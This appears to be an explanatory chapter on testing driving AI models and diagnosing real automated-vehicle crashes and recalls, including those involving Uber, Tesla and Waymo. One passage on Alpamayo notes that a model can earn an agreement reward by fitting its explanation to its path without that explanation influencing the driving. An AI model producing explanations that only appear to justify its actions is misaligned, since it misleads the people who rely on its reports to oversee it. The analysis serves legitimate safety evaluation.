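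An unchanged path isn't always a fault, because the question may contradict the images. If the light has turned red in the question but is still green in the images, a driving model that gives priority to its cameras would keep going, and on the road that could be the safer design.

### Swapping the reasons in one scene

*CausalDriveBench* also includes a small experiment on whether a model's stated reasoning influences the path it produces. In the scene, the vehicle is accelerating through a green light. The researchers replaced each model's reasoning with five alternatives: that a pedestrian is approaching, that the light has turned red, and that the vehicle should accelerate, turn left, or turn right. They also hid the images, the past motion, or both.

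With the images, the five reasons led to nearly identical paths in all four models tested. Hiding the images made OpenREAD's paths differ, and hiding its past motion too made them differ more. Alpamayo-1.5's paths never changed with the reason. Cosmos-Reason-2 and a version of Qwen3-VL produced unusable paths without images.

The paper concludes that reasoning is ornamental in current driving models, but one scene and four models can't support such a broad claim. The images also contradicted most of the substituted reasons, so a model that checked its reasoning against the scene should have rejected them. This objection applies less to the similar test by Song and colleagues, because their model's path didn't respond to contradictory images either.

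Hiding the images caused large errors in Alpamayo-1.5's path even when the model still had the past motion, whereas Qwen2.5-VL performed no worse when trained without images. A path that doesn't depend on the written reasons can therefore still depend on the scene. Alpamayo-1.5's text is poor evidence about its path, but this alone doesn't show that the model drives by a shortcut.

Alpamayo's training included a reward for agreement between its reasoning and its path, but its accuracy on questions was 34 percentage points lower than that of Cosmos-Reason-2, a relative of its base model. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from the path, scored only 2 points lower than Qwen3-VL. The paper suggests that the agreement reward may have caused Alpamayo's lower score, but the three models compared also differ in other ways. A model can also earn such a reward by fitting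 its explanation to the path, in which case the explanation would agree with the path without influencing it.

### Training on counterfactual answers

If models reason poorly about changed scenes, an obvious remedy is to train them on questions about such changes. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* tested this with accident videos and five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each model had to state whether an accident occurred and whether its own vehicle was involved, describe the scene, and decide whether to stop, slow down or keep going. A second version of each model also had to explain, before deciding, how removing the accident's cause would have prevented it.

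The extra training made most models more cautious. For Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, the share of correct decisions rose from 22% to 46% when stopping was right and fell from 59% to 45% when continuing was right. It hardly changed when slowing down was right, going from 38% to 37%. The average across the three decisions rose only from about 40% to 42%. In ordinary videos without an accident, the model chose to stop or slow down in 69% of cases, up from 25%.

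In the same study, the researchers masked the object that caused the accident, irrelevant objects or parts of the background in the frames before the collision, then checked whether the written decision changed. People who took the test changed their decisions mostly when the cause was masked. The table gives the share of decisions that changed for three of the models.

| Model | Counterfactual training | Cause masked | Irrelevant objects masked | Background masked |
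|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | No | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | Yes | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| InternVL2 (2B) | No | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| InternVL2 (2B) | Yes | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |
| VideoLLaMA2 (7B) | No | 43.4% | 39.6% | 41.4% |
| VideoLLaMA2 (7B) | Yes | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% |

InternVL2 responded slightly more to the cause than to irrelevant objects, and the training widened the gap only from 4.1 to 4.7 percentage points. In VideoLLaMA2, a similar gap disappeared after the training. A decision that changes in nearly half of cases when part of the background is missing is also very unstable. Some of the changes may be random variation between runs, because none of the three conditions repeats the unedited video. A tester should measure that variation first, as with any other perturbation.

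Adding text to ordinary videos produced similar results. After counterfactual training, Qwen2.5-VL chose to stop or slow down in 72% of cases when the added text was about hazards and in 79% when it was harmless. A model that understood the texts should have stopped or slowed down more often when they were about hazards.

The caution also appeared in planned paths. The researchers trained one model with OmniDrive's counterfactual questions and another without them. In recordings where the human driver moved at least 30 centimetres to the left, the model trained with the questions planned a sideways movement of that size in 11% of cases, compared with 30% for the other model. Most driving in nuScenes is straight, so a model that rarely moves sideways can still have a low average error on it. This could explain earlier reports that counterfactual training improves driving, even if the training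 doesn't improve a model's understanding of causes.

The study argues that counterfactual reasoning influences the decision, because the trained models assigned a lower probability to the correct text when the researchers left out the counterfactual part. But these models were trained with that part present, so removing it may have lowered the probability regardless of its content. Replacing it with a false counterfactual of the same length would be a better test.

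### The evidence from C-CoT

Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026) report in *C-CoT* that counterfactual reasoning makes driving safer. Their model describes the scene, identifies the most critical road user, estimates the current risk, considers alternative actions and then plans a path. The alternatives are to accelerate, keep the same speed or slow down during the first second, followed by the same three choices until the third second. The model judges whether each of the nine combinations would be safe. These judgments tie the reasoning to specific actions more closely than a general explanation does.

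A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model trained on scenarios from DeepAccident, a benchmark of dangerous situations at intersections, collided in 3.52% of cases, compared with 5.03% for the same model without this training. It also recognised 81.9% of unsafe situations, up from 68.7%, and its average path error over three seconds fell from 2.38 to 1.98 metres.

Most of this improvement may come from training on the benchmark's own scenarios, which the untrained model did not get. Leaving out only the counterfactual step had a much smaller effect, raising collisions from 3.52% to 3.69%. Tian and colleagues set aside a fifth of their 2,496 examples for testing. That would be about 500 examples, so both rates would correspond to roughly 18 collisions. Leaving out all four reasoning steps raised the rate to 4.72%, or about six more collisions, which is better evidence that the reasoning as a whole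 helps. But if the researchers skipped steps in a model trained to perform them, the unfamiliar format could account for some of the increase.

Greater caution, another possible explanation for the lower collision rate, doesn't fully fit the results. In scenarios without a collision, the counterfactual step reduced the path error slightly, from 1.61 to 1.58 metres, whereas needless braking would normally increase it. The step also raised the share of unsafe situations recognised from 78.0% to 81.9%.

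The reported comparisons don't rule out shortcuts. Besides the images, the model receives the recent paths of its own vehicle and of others within 30 metres. Tian and colleagues labelled an action unsafe if it left less than three seconds to a collision, which a model can largely calculate from the paths. It could therefore learn the correct safety judgements without using its cameras. A model that responded to an approaching vehicle's path would still be responding to a real cause, but the descriptions of the images would contribute nothing to its driving.

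Three further tests would settle much of this: blanking the images, adding a small false drift to the vehicle's reported motion, and reversing the judgements of the nine actions before the model plans its path. If reversing the judgements makes the model choose an action now marked safe, the counterfactual step influences the driving. If the path stays the same, the gain must come from something else in the training.

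### Using a stated reason in a diagnosis

A model's stated reason helps the tester choose the next test. If the model repeatedly labels the person with the cart "a parked trailer", the tester can try an empty cart, a cart being pulled and a real trailer before changing the weather. The wording isn't yet evidence that the model misunderstood the scene, because the vehicle's path may depend on information that never appears in the text.

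The tester next needs to check whether the text depends on the scene. They can run the original recording 20 times, and a version with the person and cart edited out another 20 times. If the text mentions a person crossing in 19 of the original runs and only 1 of the edited runs, the model has detected the person. If the text still mentions a person crossing in 12 of the edited runs, the phrase may be a stock description that the model attaches to many streets.

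If the stated reasoning changes to match the edit but the planned path doesn't change, the model has information about the person and doesn't use it for the path, much like a planner that doesn't use a correct entry in its object list. Revealing this is the most valuable thing a stated reason can add, because the path alone can't distinguish a missed pedestrian from an unused detection.

To find out what the path depends on, the tester changes the reported motion by a few per cent, then restores it and replaces the images. They can also swap the stated reason, preferably in a scene where the images support more than one. For a pedestrian standing at the kerb, "she is waiting for a friend" and "she is about to cross" are both plausible, but only the second is a reason to slow down. If the path changes with the sentence, the reasoning influences the driving in that kind of scene.

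The tester also has to assess the model's stated reasoning and its driving separately after a repair. If engineers add explanations of carts to the training data, the model may describe carts correctly and still fail to stop for them, as happened when Song and colleagues rewarded accurate descriptions. To check the repair, the tester has to repeat the failed variants and measure where the vehicle stops.

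## Investigations of real crashes and recalls

A tester can run each variant 20 times, but a crash on a public road happens once, under one set of road and traffic conditions. Official reports can still narrow the diagnosis if they record what the software detected and when. In the United States, two federal agencies publish most of these reports. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes manufacturers' recall reports. Recalls of driverless cars are usually software updates, which the company has often installed before it files the report.

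### The pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV running driving software developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the road was dry and lit, the vehicle was approaching at 45 mph, and the woman was not at a crosswalk.

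The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was still about 100 metres away. It labelled her a vehicle, and later an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never a pedestrian. It also never predicted her path correctly. According to *Blind Spot*, a secondary account, the software reset its tracking of her each time the label changed, so it had no record of her moving towards the vehicle's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around what it had classed as a stationary obstacle. It then identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned that plan.

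By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than the system's design allowed. Uber had also ruled out emergency braking that would only reduce the severity of a collision, and relied on the human operator to intervene. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash. The vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Those findings help to prevent deaths during testing, but engineers can't use them to identify which parts of the software to repair, and at least three needed attention.

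Without the braking restriction, full braking from 40 mph, starting 1.2 seconds before the crash, would have cut the impact speed to about 12 mph, assuming the dry-road friction value used earlier. If braking had started half a second later, the impact speed would have been about 27 mph. The restriction made the outcome worse, but it doesn't explain why the software hadn't slowed for her earlier.

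The unstable classification and the missing rule for pedestrians outside crosswalks are harder to separate. Smart Cities Dive's summary of NTSB's findings states that Uber had not programmed the vehicle to react to jaywalkers. It also lists "pedestrian" among the labels the software assigned, which conflicts with NTSB's final report. If the software never labelled her a pedestrian, a rule about where pedestrians cross may never have applied to her. The missing rule would then have been a further fault that the unstable labels concealed. If engineers had fixed only the labels, the software might have recognised her as a pedestrian and still predicted that she would not cross.

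Four variants of the scenario would separate misunderstanding from fragility. The correct response is the same in all four: the vehicle should stop. The table is based on the assumption that the bicycle caused the unstable labels.

| Variant | Only unstable labels | Only the missing rule | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a bicycle, no crosswalk | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Person without a bicycle, no crosswalk | Stops | Fails | Fails |
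| Person with a bicycle, on a crosswalk | Fails | Stops | Fails |
| Person without a bicycle, on a crosswalk | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The failure most likely involved both misunderstanding and fragility. The missing rule is a misunderstanding, because the software would apply the wrong expectation to any pedestrian on such a road. The unstable labels could be fragility to darkness or a misunderstanding of people who push bicycles, and repeating the scenario in daylight would help to show which. A tester should also repeat it with the labels still changing but the software prevented from resetting the track. Even an "unknown object" moving steadily into the vehicle's lane is a reason to brake, so the vehicle might have stopped in time without ever classifying the pedestrian correctly.

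Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. This is the closest thing to a second run of the scenario, but the claim comes from Uber. Uber had also made extensive changes, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

The situation was also less unusual than the darkness, the bicycle and the lack of a crosswalk suggest. At NTSB's request, the city counted pedestrians for a day along about 500 feet of the road, where there was no sidewalk, and found 66. A nearby musical event probably raised the number, and not all of the 66 will have crossed the road.

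### Worn lane markings in Mountain View

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X hit a crash barrier on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers the crash. Tesla's Autopilot automates only part of the driving, so the driver has to supervise it. The highway has six southbound lanes there, and NTSB notes that the far-left one is an exit lane for another highway.

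Autopilot's steering function was on and steered left towards the median about six seconds before the crash, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* reports that the forward collision warning gave no alert, automatic emergency braking did not activate, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

NTSB staff thought that faded paint along the left-hand lane might have caused the vehicle to take the wrong path, but could not say for sure. The crash had badly damaged the vehicle's computer, and investigators lost video that could have helped. Unlike in Tempe, they had no record of the system's labels, so they had to infer what it perceived from how it steered.

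The NTSB's report also covers earlier episodes at the same place, which make up for some of the missing evidence. A driver who regularly takes the same road unintentionally repeats a test in which the lanes, paint and barrier stay the same while the light, the traffic and the vehicle's exact position vary. If the vehicle steers towards the median more than once, the cause is more likely to be something fixed at that location than a passing shadow or a momentary sensor fault.

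To estimate how often the fault occurs, a tester also needs to count the trips without it. If, hypothetically, the vehicle steered left on 3 of 40 trips past the exit, the 95% Wilson interval for the fault rate would be 3% to 20%. Without the total number of trips, the three episodes would show only that the fault can recur.

Repetition can't show which feature caused the failure when the features always occur together, as the worn paint, the exit lane and the shape of the road do here. Repainting the line would separate the effect of the paint from the other two, provided that nothing else about the road changed and the vehicle kept the same software. If the vehicle then held its lane, the worn paint was a necessary part of the cause. If it still steered left, the layout of the exit would be the more likely cause.

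The system most likely failed because it is fragile to worn markings, since it normally follows clear ones. It may also have learned a shortcut of following the most visible line, which on most roads does mark the edge of the lane. To tell these apart, a tester could paint both lines clearly and make the wrong one slightly brighter. The vehicle should leave its lane if the system follows the brightest line, and stay in it if the system is only fragile to worn markings.

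Tesla's later software update suggests that its engineers also suspected the markings. According to GlobalSpec, the update aimed to improve recognition of poor and faded lane markings, but also of slopes and sharper curves, so it doesn't isolate the cause. Worn paint can't explain why the vehicle gave no warning of the barrier and did not brake. That failure needs a separate test, in which the vehicle approaches the same kind of barrier in a clearly marked lane.

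### Two collisions with one pickup in Phoenix

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a central turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane to the right. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a filing that US law requires for recalls.

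Waymo attributes the defect to a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. It says the vehicle's rearmost wheels were turned and that the vehicle stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following directly behind. Waymo doesn't explain what the software predicted or why, and it entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause.

The second collision is strong evidence that the fault was systematic. A defective sensor or a chance processing error in one car is an unlikely explanation for both collisions. If cars with this software failed in only 10% of such encounters, two failures in two encounters would occur 1% of the time. The Wilson interval for the failure rate, given two failures in two encounters, is 34% to 100%. Both figures assume that no other Waymo car passed the tow truck safely, which outsiders can't check.

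A systematic fault can still be either misunderstanding or fragility. The software may have lacked any correct way to predict the motion of a vehicle towed at an angle, or it may have handled small angles and failed at large ones. Misunderstanding seems more likely, because the two cars failed from different starting positions and Waymo attributes the failure to a particular configuration rather than poor visibility. Testing the software with the pickup turned in steps from straight to its actual angle would show which it was. A tester should also try the tow truck in an ordinary lane, because its unusual position may have contributed to the failure.

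Waymo installed a fix on all 444 affected vehicles between December 20, 2023 and January 12, 2024. Waymo (2024) writes that it had developed, tested and validated the fix beforehand. A list of the variants it tested the fix on would help more to diagnose the failure than the statement that the fix worked.

### Stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children. In many US states, drivers have to stop for a bus with flashing red lights and wait until it turns them off. Many of the cars stopped or slowed down, then moved off too early.

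According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

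The most likely diagnosis is a misunderstanding in the planner. The car had responded to the bus, so a failure to detect it is unlikely. The planner then ranked the rule against blocking a bus above the rule to wait for it. The car also wrongly predicted that the bus was trying to get past, when it was loading children.

Waymo could compare two software releases, which the Tempe and Mountain View investigators could not do. The features for priority vehicles were present before August, but the behaviour appeared only with the new release. To confirm the explanation, a tester would run the same scenario on the August release with and without those features. Correcting the prediction without changing the ranking would show whether the wrong prediction was necessary for the failure. Waymo's repair changed the ranking. If the prediction error remains, it could cause problems in other scenarios,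 such as behind a public bus at a stop.

Waymo installed the repair between November 5 and 17, 2025, but violations continued. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the Texas school district, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road. Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, because the installation took until November 17.

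That can't explain the violation of January 12, 2026, which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes in a preliminary account. On a clear, dry morning, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with strobing red lights and extended stop arms. The car asked a remote assistant, a person who advises it but doesn't drive it, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

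The car's behaviour looked the same as in the autumn, but the cause seems to have been different. The old fault arose from a wrong ranking of rules, while in January a human assistant gave the car false information. Someone who only counted violations would take both as evidence that the repair had failed. To test the new explanation, engineers could replay the scene with the answer "Yes" and with no answer. If the car waits both times, the assistant's reply caused the violation.

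Why the software asked the question still needs explaining, because it should rarely need help to recognise flashing lights in daylight. A tester could vary the light pattern, the distance and the model of bus, and record when the software asks for help. Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on light patterns and conditions, which suggests that its engineers were also examining how the cars perceive the signals.

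It is harder to tell whether violations became less frequent. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January, five more than in its November letter. The district had earlier put the rate at 1.5 a week. If about six of the eight weeks in between were school weeks, we would expect about nine violations at that rate, and would see five or fewer by chance about 12% of the time. The figures fit Waymo's claim of "material improvement" but don't establish it.

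In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had recorded happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

NHTSA's statement shows that the failures continued after the repair, but not that the repair had no effect. The period before the repair lasted about two months, and the one after it nearly a year. With invented figures of 20 incidents before and 30 after, most would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. Waymo's statement is also incomplete because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, and Waymo lists an uncited event on September 22, 2025 as the first known case. According to Engadget's *NHTSA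 investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA also intends to identify the causes of the later incidents. Those causes would be more useful for diagnosis than another total.

### Closed freeway lanes and flooded roads

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A diagnosis needs to distinguish these causes, but Waymo's explanation leaves open which one led to the failure, or whether both did.

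The two groups of events in the filing may have had different causes. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps on six occasions, five of them on the same day. Waymo writes that these cars did not recognise the signs, which suggests a perception failure. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo gives both explanations for these entries.

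A tester could separate the explanations by keeping the cones and removing the other hazards. If the cars stay out of the closed lane, the wrong priority is the better explanation. If they still enter it, the tester would mark the zone correctly in the planner's input. A car that then stays out had failed to recognise the zone. Seven cars on one day provide little evidence about other construction zones, because cars that meet the same cones repeat one scene.

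Waymo's repair addressed every possible explanation at once. It improved recognition, changed the priorities, lowered the speed in suspected construction zones, and gave remote assistants more ways to help. This makes sense if the aim is to keep cars away from workers, but success would not have shown which explanation was right. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the cars from the state's freeways. The department stressed that these incidents happened after corrective actions for similar ones in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

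A clearer case occurred on April 20, 2026, when a Waymo car without passengers detected water that was potentially too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car slowed down but still drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on faster roads. The car would have passed a test that, like the coarse rules described earlier, required it only to "slow down".

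Since the car detected the water, the most likely cause is a wrong rule in the planner. But the word "potentially" could also mean that the software was unable to judge the depth and slowed the car because of that uncertainty. Engineers could tell which explanation is right by giving the software the true depth in a simulator. If the car still drives in, the rule is wrong. If it stops, they need a better depth estimate or a more cautious response when the estimate is uncertain.

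Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This reduces the risk without repairing the fault, so an absence of further incidents would not support either diagnosis. NHTSA asked Waymo for an amended report because the first did not describe the remedy in the way the rules require.

### What incident reports leave out

No controlled comparison has been made public for any of these cases. The closest substitute is comparing failures before and after a software update, but updates usually contain more than one change. Waymo's school-bus update, for example, also included other improvements to how its cars behave around stopped buses. Traffic, weather, the number of cars and how closely school officials watch can also change over the same months.

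The developer also holds most of the evidence. NHTSA opened its school-bus inquiry because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It then had to request information from Waymo to determine how widespread the problem was (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). A week after Waymo had finished installing a fix, NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it had implemented a suitable one (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

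Recall filings include little of what the logs contain. They must describe the defect and the remedy, but a description such as "incorrectly predicted the future motion" fits several faults. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, about collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, lists the cause as "NR". A tester would want to know whether the software missed the chains, detected them but judged them harmless, or planned a path too close to them. The sensors might miss a thin chain but are less likely to miss a gate, so one recall may cover several causes.

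Some reports also leave open whether there was a fault at all. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA. To diagnose the collision, a tester would need the car's speed and its distance from the child when the child came into view. Assuming the earlier braking figures and a half-second delay, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 5 from 20 km/h. If the child appeared 7 metres ahead, only the slower car could have stopped in time. Any fault would then be the car's speed as it passed the double-parked vehicles.

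The largest gap in incident reports is that they omit successful drives, so they can reveal a shortcut only after it fails. For example, an automated car might wait behind a school bus only because the car ahead is waiting. This breaks no law and nobody reports it, so the car's record is as clean as that of a car that responds to the bus's lights. The records will differ only after the driver ahead pulls away and the car follows.

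Crash investigations occasionally rule out a shortcut. In Austin on January 12, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, so it can't have been copying a car ahead that time. To look for shortcuts more systematically, a developer would have to search its logs for uneventful encounters with stopped buses and compare the car's behavior when another car was waiting ahead with its behavior when none was. An outside investigator would need data from thousands of uneventful drives, which crash investigations don't usually collect.

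### Claims that a failure is rare

Developers have an interest in describing a failure as rare, because that makes a recall look like a precaution and weakens the case for restrictions. In its Phoenix filing, Waymo calls encounters with such a towed vehicle "exceptionally rare". After the construction-zone incidents of November 2026, the company described them as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, while the California regulator called them recurring.

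The Phoenix claim may well be true, but it concerns how often cars meet the situation. A diagnosis depends on how often cars fail when they meet it, and the only two encounters Waymo describes both ended in a collision.

Government Technology reports that NHTSA put Waymo's total driving at 100 million miles in its notice on the school-bus inquiry. A situation that a car meets once in 5 million miles would have occurred about 20 times over that distance, so it could still be an edge case that needs design work.

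Waymo's overall safety figures also can't show whether a car has the right rule for a stopped school bus, because they average over every kind of driving. Waymo told The Independent that its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes with injured pedestrians as would be expected from human benchmarks. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the newspaper's analysis of federal data found a falling crash rate per million miles, although the number of accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. These figures do matter for deciding whether the cars should be on the road.

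The comparison with human drivers has the same limit. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, and in Austin on January 12 five other vehicles also passed the bus. This context helps in judging the added risk, but human drivers make such mistakes for many separate reasons, while a single fault can affect every car in a fleet that runs the same software.

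The developer's interest justifies checking its claims but not dismissing them. Waymo found the September 22 school-bus event through its own monitoring, and it filed the Phoenix and school-bus recalls even though nobody had been hurt. It is also the only party that can count all the encounters. When a company claims that a failure is rare, a regulator could therefore ask how many times the fleet met the situation, how many times it failed, and how many of those failures the company found without a citation or complaint. For school buses, the district's cameras provide an independent check on the count of failures.
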